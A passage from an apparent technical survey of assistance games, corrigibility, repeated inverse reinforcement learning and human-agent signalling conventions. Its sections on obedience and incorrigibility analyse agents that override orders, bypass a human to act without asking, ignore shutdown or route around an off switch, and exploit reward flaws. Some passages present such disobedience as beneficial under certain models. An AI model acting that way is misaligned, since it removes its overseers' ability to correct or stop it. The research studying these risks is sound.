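*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game of this kind, in which the human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The paper defines the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects compared with always obeying. The advantage can therefore be above zero only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

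"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot estimates the goal from all past orders, then takes the action that is best for the probability-weighted average of the possible goals. On average, this is never worse than obeying, provided that the robot's model is correct. The robot obeys every order only if the human always gives the best one. If its estimate converges on the true goal, it ends up following orders only when they are right. For example, if 90% of a manager's orders are the best ones, the agent would eventually obey her 90% of the time.

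In the paper's simulations, with 10 possible actions and 10 features, the robot obeyed less as it learned. When the human made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from autonomy because it had more mistakes to fix. But this larger gain took longer to appear, because an error-prone person's orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

The robot in this model can obey or disobey, but it can't ask, "Section 3 is now the cost table. Do you still want to delete it?" If it could ask quickly and easily, it would request confirmation in many of the cases where it now refuses. The result is more relevant when there is no time to ask, or when the person would repeat the mistake if asked.

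Even with a human who never errs, it can be best not to consult her. Garber and colleagues show this for cases in which each player knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

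| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, running the code would earn −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it would earn +2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then earns 1 on average. When the agent asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and modern code earns 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75, and this pair of policies is the only optimal one.

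So the agent sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, and both of them are better off. The agent could avoid this by telling her which code it has. She could then decide every case correctly, for an average of 2, and the agent could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the agent can communicate everything it has observed. More generally, an agent can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows.

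Giving the human more information or letting the agent send a few more messages can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent asks about only one of the two kinds of code. In some games, a single extra message takes the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring.

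The examples show that these effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues say they don't know how often such games arise in practice. They also point out that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. A person might accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to approve every deletion herself, but an agent that maximises only the payoff in the table would ignore that preference.

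### Refusals caused by a wrong model

An agent may also ignore an order because its model of the human is wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out a feature that the human cares about. The robot won't follow an order even once if no goal it can represent makes that order the best choice. Adding irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, because some goal can then explain almost any order. The researchers therefore recommend a model that is too complex over one that is too simple.

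Whether a robot follows an order also depends on how it estimates the human's goal. It can ignore its prior beliefs and use the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the goal that makes the human's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a limit on how extreme the estimate can be, this robot follows the human's first order if any possible goal would justify it. A robot that averages over its beliefs about the goal can override that order if it starts out sure enough of a different goal, as the literal agent did in the block-building game.

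This also gives the robot a way to detect that its model is wrong. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always agree with the first orders it receives. If it often disagrees with them, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should become more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

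*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that such safeguards are not enough to ensure *corrigibility*, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains as cooperating with a correction despite the usual incentives to resist being shut down or modified. In Carey's example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the agent's formula contains a single programming error, a plus typed in place of the minus, which makes the agent calculate 2 or 54 instead.

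The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, because both of its figures are above 1. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Every other outcome is worth at most 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, before the damage happens. The faulty agent carries on anyway, because it expects a value of at least 2 from doing so. The order gives the agent information about θ, but its mistake is about what θ implies. The theorems of the off-switch game and of Milli and colleagues don't apply, because they require the agent's belief to be correct given its evidence.

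He also examines several ways to repair the example:

- **A hard-coded shutdown.** The agent must obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations. The human orders the safe action and, if the agent ignores her, shuts it down. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach the risky outcome by a route on which she can't shut it down, it takes that route.
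- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agent now shuts down, but so does the working one, and neither does anything useful.
- **Compensation for shutting down.** The agent receives exactly what it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button costs it a little. If it can gain slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's parts for something else, it does so.

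ARCHES draws a milder lesson from Carey's paper, that an agent can be incorrigible if its uncertainty about the reward is not specified appropriately. The example supports this reading too. Suppose the faulty agent had given the correct formula a probability of only 10%, and had assumed that a human orders a shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time. After one shutdown order, it would have been about 91% sure that this formula was right and that θ was 1, and it would have stopped.

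Carey answers that designers would have to anticipate every such error. An agent uncertain about everything that could matter would have to reason over all possible worlds and values, which no computer can do. Real systems will use shortcuts, which may contain mistakes too. He would rather rely on one small, verified component that obeys shutdown orders than on an entire prior and reward formula being right. That seems the better choice for an off switch, which people need most when something else has already gone wrong. But his examples show that the component also has to stop the agent from bypassing it.

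*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a similar problem as a "no-go" result for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, while the agent can also tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum, so it has a reason to prefer tampering. This setting fits an agent whose reward is a number it can overwrite, but it fits the ideal assistance game less well, because changing a stored number doesn't change what the human wants.

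### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised an objection he called the *problem of fully updated deference*, which applies even without a programming error. An uncertain agent defers because it can learn something from the human's decision. Once it has taken account of all the evidence it can get, it can learn nothing more from her decision, and its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to accept being stopped.

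The agent may be able to learn without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision about the landlord's email 10% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 6 − 14 × 0.1 = 4.6. If the agent could find out from her calendar and messages whether she had decided to move, and be wrong only 2% of the time, deciding for itself would be worth 6 − 14 × 0.02 = 5.72. The agent would then do better by reading her messages than by asking her, even though its initial uncertainty is the same.

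A defender of assistance games can reply that the manager loses nothing if the agent is right about what she wants. The agent will then send only emails she would approve of, and if she tries to stop one, she is making a mistake by her own standards. This is a good reply insofar as the objection concerns refusals that serve the human.

It doesn't cover an agent that has learned everything it can within a wrong model. If the agent is 99% sure that the email is good, it expects 9.7 from acting. It makes the same calculation whether its confidence is justified or comes from a missing feature, a bad prior or a sign error. If the confidence is unjustified, the email may be worth −20, and the agent will interpret the manager's attempt to stop it as either the 1% chance that the email is bad or a mistake by the manager. More evidence doesn't necessarily help, because the agent interprets it with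 the same model.

The designer therefore has to decide how far to trust the agent's model. Suppose the agent is 95% sure about the email and the manager makes mistakes 20% of the time. If the model is right, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 7.4, so a rule that forces the agent to defer loses 1.1. If the model is wrong and the email is certain to be bad, acting loses 20 and deferring loses only 4, so the rule reduces the loss by 16. The rule is worthwhile if the chance that the model is wrong is above 1.1/17.1, or about 6.4%. The agent's 95% doesn't include that chance, because the agent calculated it assuming the model was right.

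## How repeated correction narrows down a fixed goal

An agent that correctly infers what a person wants in one task can still misjudge what she wants in the next, because the first task may never have tested what matters in the second. How much the agent learns from repeated corrections depends less on their number than on how much the situations in which they occur differ.

### What one task leaves open

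Suppose a traveller books trains through an agent, and the agent knows only that she values an hour saved at between £0 and £40. Every Monday she makes the same trip, on which a train an hour faster costs £10 more, and she always pays. The agent learns on the first Monday that an hour is worth at least £10 to her, and it learns nothing from the next fifty. If she then plans a trip on which a train an hour faster costs £22 more, the agent has to guess whether she would pay for it.

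Well-chosen fares settle the question quickly:

| Extra fare for the faster train | What she does | What an hour may be worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| No offer yet | – | £0 to £40 |
| £20 | Pays | £20 to £40 |
| £30 | Declines | £20 to £30 |
| £25 | Pays | £25 to £30 |

Each fare is in the middle of the remaining range, so each answer halves it. After three offers the range is £5 wide, and three more would narrow it to 63 pence. The agent learns nothing from offers outside the range, because it already knows that she would refuse to pay £45 and would accept a faster train at no extra cost, but it also makes no mistakes on those offers.

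When she cares about several things, the tasks have to vary in more ways. If every faster train is also quieter, her bookings will never show whether she is paying for speed or for quiet. Her options have to include a fast, noisy train at least once.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to identify a person's reward, if the environments differ in the right way and the person chooses somewhat randomly, roughly as the Boltzmann model describes. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that designers can use to check whether two environments differ in this way. It also describes cases where the reward stays ambiguous but the data are still good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment.

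Repeated correction can't fully determine the reward, because adding the same number to the reward of every state doesn't change the best choice in any task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is the only ambiguity left in their model across all possible tasks. They remove it by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

### A new task after every surprise

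In repeated IRL, an agent performs a series of tasks for the same human. Each task has its own reward R, which the agent knows. The human also has a reward θ, which is hidden from the agent and stays the same in every task, and she judges behaviour by the sum, θ + R. In Amin and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, R rewards completing a parallel park, while θ covers courtesy to other drivers, which is much harder to write down. A car that maximised R alone might park perfectly but box in the cars around it.

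In the simplest version, the agent chooses the tasks and the human demonstrates the best behaviour in each. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent can find θ to within an error of ε after a number of tasks proportional to log(1/ε). The proof repeatedly halves the range of possible values, as in the train fare example. In every state except the reference state, the human can either stay there forever or move to the reference state, which is worth zero. If she stays, θ + R for that state is at least zero, and if she leaves, it is at most zero. The agent then changes R for the next task so that the break-even point falls in the middle of the remaining range for θ in that state.

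If each component of θ is between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find all of them to within 0.01. The number of states doesn't matter, because every demonstration includes the human's choice in every state. But with a million states, each demonstration contains a million choices, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of the human's effort. The agent must also be free to invent tasks, and a travel agent that can't set fares doesn't have that freedom. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats the case where the agent can change the environment but not the task reward, and nearly the same proof works there.

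### When someone else chooses the tasks

The agent usually doesn't choose its own tasks, so Amin and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by no more than ε, the human accepts it and says nothing. Otherwise she counts it as a mistake and demonstrates the best policy.

The agent can't be sure of learning θ here, because the adversary might repeat one task forever, but it can limit its mistakes. Suppose the traveller's agent always books as if an hour were worth the midpoint of the remaining range, which is £20 at first. If the fast train costs £26 extra, the agent books the slow one. If she objects, an hour must be worth more than £26 to her, and the range shrinks to between £26 and £40. The agent can make a mistake only when the extra fare lies between the midpoint and her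 true value, so every mistake removes at least half the range. So at most five mistakes can cost her more than £1 each, however often she travels.

When the human has d separate concerns, the range becomes a region in d dimensions, and the agent uses an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, to keep track of it:

1. It draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains every possible θ and finds its centre, c.
2. In each task, it takes the action that would be best if θ were equal to c.
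3. If the human is satisfied, it changes nothing.
4. If she demonstrates a better action, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through c, discards the half that fits her demonstration worse, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

The cut never removes the true θ. Let x be the features of the agent's action and x* those of the human's. Hers is better by more than ε under θ + R, and no better under c + R, or the agent would have chosen it. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels R and leaves:

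(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

This places θ on the side that the agent keeps. Each cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed proportion, which is 4.4% with ten concerns. The volume also can't fall below a certain size, because no cut removes a point that is within ε/2 of θ in every component. So the agent must run out of mistakes, after at most:

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

With ten concerns and an ε of 0.1, the upper bound is about 1,065 mistakes, far more than anyone would put up with. But the bound covers the worst possible sequence of tasks, and it doesn't rise with the number of tasks or available actions.

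Amin and colleagues also prove that the adversary can force any agent to make at least a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε). The adversary hides each component of θ at random and then asks about one component at a time, always setting R so that the two answers are equally likely and any agent is wrong about half the time. Each pass through the d components causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the uncertainty about each component, and there are about log(1/ε) passes. The agent that chose its own tasks avoided the factor d because it could ask about every component at once. The upper bound grows roughly with d² and the lower bound with d, so the paper leaves open how many mistakes are unavoidable.

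These bounds assume that the human reveals her whole policy. If she shows only a single run, chance may make it misleading. Amin and colleagues have her start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The agent collects a batch of these corrections before each cut, which raises the bound by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

The human must also notice every significant mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't realise it is worse. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so when the loss is hidden, as when a traveller never hears about a cheaper ticket she would have wanted.

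### Few mistakes without knowing the goal

An agent can stop making mistakes long before it knows θ, as on the Monday trips. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the agent err any more, its estimate is within ε of θ in every component. But an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring this about. A long record without mistakes is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, since the tasks may just have been alike, and the traveller's agent could still err on a different kind of trip.

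Even an agent that can set the task reward may not be able to identify θ if the environment is fixed. When every available action has the same amount of some feature, or of some combination of features, the agent can't learn from the human's choices how much she values it. The more the actions differ in every feature and combination of features, the more accurately the agent can identify θ.

Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, judge an agent by its regret because nobody can infer the parts of a goal that don't affect the observed choices. Regret is the right measure if future tasks resemble past ones, but when the agent is about to move to a new kind of work, the parts that didn't affect earlier choices may start to matter.

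A count of mistakes also treats a slightly bad booking and a terrible one alike. Closely related research instead adds up the losses from all the mistakes. In this setting, the agent recommends an option in each round and then always sees what the person prefers. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with navigation apps in mind in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*. One of their algorithms kept the total loss to about d · log T over T rounds, so the loss could still grow, but very slowly.

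In the train example, a mistake costs at most half the width of the remaining range, so the traveller loses at most £20 + £10 + £5 + …, or £40, over her lifetime. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for any number of concerns in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. If the lists of features and of preferences are scaled to a length of at most 1, the loss in a single round is at most 2, and the total loss stays below 13√d however many rounds there are, where d is the number of concerns. With ten concerns, the bound is about 40, equal to the loss from twenty of the worst possible rounds. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

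The proof also holds when the human is imperfect. Her choice only has to be at least as good, by her own standards, as the agent's recommendation, even if a better option exists. Real people can meet this condition much more easily than they can give the optimal demonstrations required in repeated IRL. It also fits how people edit drafts, since an edit usually improves a draft without perfecting it.

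A bounded total still allows endless tiny mistakes, because the adversary can offer fares closer and closer to the traveller's true value. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) shows when the number of mistakes is also finite. The main condition is a margin, meaning that under some possible set of preferences, the person's choice beats every alternative by at least a fixed amount in every round. Problems with whole-number options have this margin if there is always a single best option. If fares come only in whole pounds and an hour is worth £27.50 to the traveller, the agent only has to learn that her limit is between £27 and £28. It will make at most five mistakes while learning this, counting even the smallest.

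### When the agent's own behaviour poses the question

An agent that works alongside a person can create new situations for her by behaving differently. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study this in a maze where a human tries to reach a target and an agent unlocks doors without knowing where the target is. At the start of each episode, the agent commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds with her own. Changing the door policy changes the maze she faces, so the agent in effect designs the environments in which it observes her.

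Suppose the human always responds optimally and the agent's policies can create any maze, or more generally any rule for how her actions change the state. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the agent then has a policy for which her response is consistent only with the true reward, apart from adding a constant or rescaling. The scale stays unknown because, unlike the fares in the train example, nothing in the maze has a known value, but the agent can find the best policy without it. A single episode could therefore be enough. However, the agent can't choose that policy at the start, because the choice depends on the reward it is trying to learn. It can still use one episode to test whether a particular candidate reward is right.

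Few agents can reshape the world this freely, so the paper also gives an algorithm that needs milder assumptions. In each episode, the agent picks a reward at random from those that fit all the human's responses so far, plays the best policy for it, and uses her new response to rule out more rewards. Its average regret falls to zero over time if her response can expose any wrong reward that leads to poor cooperation. Otherwise, the agent could get stuck. For example, if it wrongly believes the target is in the east and opens only the doors that lead there, the human may go east because no other way is open, and the agent will take this as confirmation. The proof doesn't establish how fast regret falls.

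Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the method with simulated humans. In one environment, a cart moved around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards. The agent unlocked two of the four doors around the cart at each step, and the human, who knew where the rewards were, chose the direction. After a few episodes, the agent had much lower regret than standard IRL applied to the human's response to a single, randomly chosen policy. The same was true in randomly generated environments with 200 states.

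In a harder version of the task, the human chose Boltzmann-rationally and the agent saw only her path. More paths through the same maze improved the agent's estimate, but paths through new mazes improved it much more. This supports the claim that variety matters more than quantity, although the results are averages of only five or ten runs and no real person took part. A human who makes mistakes also makes planning harder, because the agent may no longer have one policy that is best from every starting point.

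The same idea works for objectives that people write down. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that He and Dragan introduced in 2021. In this method, the learner looks for an unusual environment in which the human's stated reward fails, so that the human can revise it.

### When the stated objective leaves something out

Corrections may also be necessary within a single task, because the agent's work changes what matters most. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the agent's objective. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so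 the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

With invented starting values, the course of events is as follows:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| On the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

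At first the incomplete objective works well, because revenue and engagement are scarce and worth more than the diversity and well-being they displace. The total rises to 20, the highest possible value. But because the objective omits diversity and well-being, the system keeps reducing them to gain more revenue and engagement until none is left, and the designers end up worse off than before they switched it on.

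The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an attribute missing from the objective can fall low enough, the total value eventually drops below any given level. This happens with any incomplete objective and any method of optimisation, provided that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the human. This condition typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is.

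The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't change the missing attributes. If the recommender could raise revenue and engagement without affecting diversity or well-being, any gain on its objective would also benefit the designers. But it is hard to build an agent that avoids changing things its designers haven't specified.

The other remedy is to let the human replace the objective at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, the agent destroys a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she can react, and the best she can guarantee herself is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Regular updates are certain to help only under further conditions:

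- The agent is *efficient*, which means that it gives up a missing attribute only as far as this helps with the ones in its objective.
- The human knows which attributes are most valuable to her at the moment, relative to what they cost, and puts those in the objective.
- The agent changes the world only a little between updates. If it works twice as fast, she has to check twice as often.

Under these conditions, every step improves the total, but the improvement may stop short of the best outcome. Suppose the objective has room for two attributes, and the system has reached 4 for three attributes and 7.2 for the fourth, for a total of 19.2. The three scarce attributes are now equally valuable, so the human can't pick out a top two, and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that she can reach 20 if the agent also leaves the attributes missing from the objective unchanged.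 At each step, she then names the most and least valuable attributes, and the agent gives up some of the least valuable for more of the most valuable.

Developers already update objectives this way when they repeat RLHF with fresh human judgements. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that models tended to exploit flaws in the learned reward less with each repetition, as the reward came closer to the true preferences. But with some methods of starting each new round, the model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so updating the objective doesn't automatically undo the damage from the previous one.

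### How these models differ from CIRL

All these models keep the human's goal fixed, as CIRL does, and assume she knows it. They differ in what changes between rounds and how the human and the agent respond.

| Model | What changes between rounds | What the human does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | The state and the agent's belief | Acts for the total reward, which may include teaching | Plans with its belief about θ |
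| Repeated IRL | The task | Demonstrates the best behaviour after a costly mistake | Rules out values of θ |
| Interactive IRL | The agent's policy | Responds to that policy | Rules out rewards, or revises its belief if she errs |
| Updated objective | The state and the stated objective | Replaces the objective or stops the agent | Maximises what it was told |

The definition of a CIRL game allows a series of tasks, as long as the state records which one is current. An optimal agent would then look for informative tasks whenever the information was worth the reward given up to get it. Amin and colleagues say that CIRL considers only a single environment, so the ambiguity of IRL remains, but this is true of the examples in the original CIRL paper rather than of the definition. Repeated IRL does add a limit on the number of mistakes that holds for any sequence of tasks and needs no prior over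 θ. CIRL's optimal policies have no such guarantee if the shared prior is wrong.

Repeated and interactive IRL treat the human as literal rather than pedagogic, meaning that she doesn't choose her actions to teach the agent. A traveller who knew how her agent learned might volunteer that she would pay up to £27 to save an hour, or turn down one good fare to correct the agent's false impression. The bounds don't depend on such help, so they may be too pessimistic for people who give it.

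Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent is the furthest from CIRL because it has no belief about what its objective leaves out. Each new objective replaces the last, and the human has to keep correcting the agent even though she has known her goal all along. The agent also has no reason to allow these corrections, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution depends on it not hindering them, and refer to the off-switch game on this point. An agent that took each stated objective as evidence about θ, as in CIRL, would have a reason to allow corrections while it was still unsure what she had left out.

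## How a human and an agent learn each other's signals

The traveller's agent could learn from her bookings because it knew what a booking meant. If she paid for the faster train, saving an hour was worth at least the extra fare to her. Many signals, such as a mark in a margin or a tap on a robot's arm, mean only what the two partners take them to mean, and at first the partners may interpret them differently.

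### Two marks and two conventions

In the earlier example of the star and the underline, suppose the manager marks every section and wants half of them expanded and the other half cut. If the pair earns 1 for a section when the agent does what she wanted and 0 when it does the opposite, their average reward per section is:

| | Agent expands after a star and cuts after an underline | Agent cuts after a star and expands after an underline | Agent ignores the marks |
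|---|---|---|---|
| Her star means "expand" and her underline "cut" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Her star means "cut" and her underline "expand" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

This is a small version of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes it as a game of perfect common interest, because both players always receive the same reward. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes a *convention* in Lewis's sense as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem. Once both players use a star to mean "expand", neither gains by switching alone.

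Having a common interest doesn't settle which convention they should use. Suppose the manager starts with the first row of the table and the agent with the second column. The agent gets the first section wrong, and both of them notice. If each then adopts the other's convention, they are mismatched again, and they will fail on every section for as long as both keep switching. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, there is a 50% chance after every failure that exactly one of them switches, and they get two sections wrong on average. If only the agent switches, they get only the first section wrong.

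Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote to the original CIRL paper and leave it to future work.

Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves can also have trouble with new partners. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* notes that in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, policies that score well together fail with partners that learned separately. Practice against copies is less risky in a two-player contest such as chess, where a good enough policy guarantees a certain result against any opponent. A shared reward removes that guarantee because the result depends on what the partner expects.

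Language models can fail to coordinate in the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) asked models to design a signalling convention for two players who cannot talk. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square to mean that the correct lever was the same as last time and a circle to mean that it had changed. Gemini 3 Pro matched options in alphabetical order, so apple went with blue and orange with red. Each rule is sensible, but these two and a third from Grok 4.1 Fast were incompatible with one another.

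### Measuring how well a pair learns

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient methods with a proof that two separate learners will end up with a good convention. The players meet for T rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The human sees her goal θ for this round and acts.
2. The agent sees her action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

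In the office example, each round is one section of a report, and θ is what the manager wants done with that section. What she wants can therefore change from round to round, in a sequence fixed before play starts. Only the manager knows θ, so only she can work out after each round what reward any other mark and response would have produced.

The paper measures success by *assistance regret*:

assistance regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

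A fixed pair is a convention that both players keep for all T rounds, and the best one is chosen with hindsight. The benchmark is α times the total that the best fixed pair would have earned, where α is between 0 and 1, and regret is how far the players fall short of that benchmark. Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 sections and the players earned 550. If α is 1, their regret is 350. If α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the benchmark is about 569 and their regret is about 19. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players do at least as well as the benchmark.

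The paper's guarantees use the lower benchmark. Meeting that benchmark would be a poor result in the two-mark game, where an agent that ignores the marks already gets 50% of the maximum. But a planner can check every convention in a game that small, so the lower benchmark matters only when there are too many conventions to check.

### Too few signals for the goals

To see why large games are difficult, suppose the manager can put one of two marks at the top of a draft but might need any of six kinds of report, all equally likely. The agent knows three ways to revise a draft:

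| Revision | Kinds of report it suits |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 |

The agent's policy is a list that gives one revision for each mark, and the manager's best reply is to use the mark that leads to the revision she likes most. For a goal θ, the value of a list S is therefore:

V(S; θ) = max over (aᴴ, aᴬ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ)

Here aᴴ is a mark, aᴬ is the revision that follows it, and r is the reward.

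This value is *submodular*, which means that an addition never becomes more useful as the list gets longer. Revision C adds three kinds of report to the coverage of an empty list, but only the sixth kind to that of a list that already contains A. A planner that starts with A, because A suits the most reports, can cover only five kinds with two marks. The best list, B and C, covers all six.

*Maximum coverage* is the hard problem of choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible. The researchers show that every such problem can be rewritten as an assistance game, with the items as goals, the sets as responses and the number of sets allowed as the number of signals. An efficient learner that reliably beat the 63% limit would therefore also beat the known limit for maximum coverage, which is impossible unless RP = NP.

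To reach 63%, the paper's algorithm first works with mixed policies, such as "after a star, choose B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3". It can improve these in small steps with standard methods for smooth problems. Then it draws one definite response for each mark.

The draw loses part of the reward. Suppose there are ten marks, and each has a 10% chance of getting a response that suits the manager's present goal. Under the score for mixed policies, these chances add up to 100%, so the goal counts as fully served. But when the responses are drawn, all ten may be unsuitable. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one response is suitable is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With more marks and proportionally smaller chances, it falls towards 63%.

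### A steady human and a quick agent

So far one planner has chosen both policies, but in the real game each player learns separately. To solve this, the human runs the planner's algorithm herself, which she can do because she has seen all the past goals. In each round she follows the human half of the latest plan.

The agent never sees the plan. It keeps a separate learner for each thing the human might do, so one learns what to do after a star and another what to do after an underline. Each learner tries responses and comes to favour those that have earned the most, but it gives more weight to recent rounds so that its preferences can change.

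Whenever the human's plan changes, some of what the agent has learned is out of date. The paper's central lemma divides the cost accordingly:

assistance regret ≤ regret of the planner's algorithm + regret of the agent in following the plan

A small allowance also covers the chance that the plan changes unusually often. The second term grows with the number of changes, so the pair does best if the human is stable and the agent adapts quickly. Likewise, with the two marks, one player had to keep the same choice while the other switched.

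To keep the plan stable, the planner's algorithm rarely changes its mixed policy and reuses the same random numbers whenever it draws definite responses, so the plan can change only when the mixed policy does. Over T rounds, the number of changes grows roughly as √T, which is about 100 for 10,000 rounds. The agent's regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of changes, or T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, that is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000.

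The players can learn faster if they agree on a code before they start. When the plan changes, the human plays a secret string of actions to announce the change, then spells out the agent's new policy in code. The agent no longer has to discover the policy by trial and error, and the regret grows only as T^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

Without constants and logarithms, the regret per round is:

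| Rounds | No code (T^(3/4) in total) | Code agreed beforehand (T^(1/2) in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

To halve the regret per round, the players need 16 times as many rounds without a code and four times as many with one.

But the constants are large. If each player has five actions, the bound for players without a code multiplies the T^(3/4) term by 25. If the constant that the theorem leaves unstated is 1, the bound at 10,000 rounds is 2.5 per round, even without the logarithm. No round can earn more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until it falls below 1 per round, which takes roughly 400,000 rounds. The players may do much better than the bound, and the researchers say that its dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The theorem proves that learning succeeds eventually, but not that it succeeds within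 a person's lifetime.

While the human is signalling with the code, she isn't choosing her actions for the task. If she and the agent each have five actions and interact for 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 12 actions and the new policy another five. The announcement has to be this long to keep the chance that she plays it by accident during normal work to at most 1 in 10,000. If the plan changed 100 times, signalling would take up 1,700 rounds.

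### How far this describes people

The method is much harder for the human than for the agent. The agent only has to know its own possible actions and see the rewards, and it can use any algorithm that adapts quickly enough. The human has to remember every past goal, run an optimisation that nobody could do in their head, and follow the result even when another mark seems more natural. The researchers haven't tested the method with people.

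The lemma may be more useful in practice than the algorithm. It holds for any planner's algorithm and quantifies the effect of inconsistency, so it suggests that a user makes her agent's task easier by marking drafts consistently, even if her system isn't the best possible. She could also explain the system. "From now on, a star means cut" takes one sentence, compared with 17 rounds in code. This works because she and the agent already share a language, which the theorem doesn't assume.

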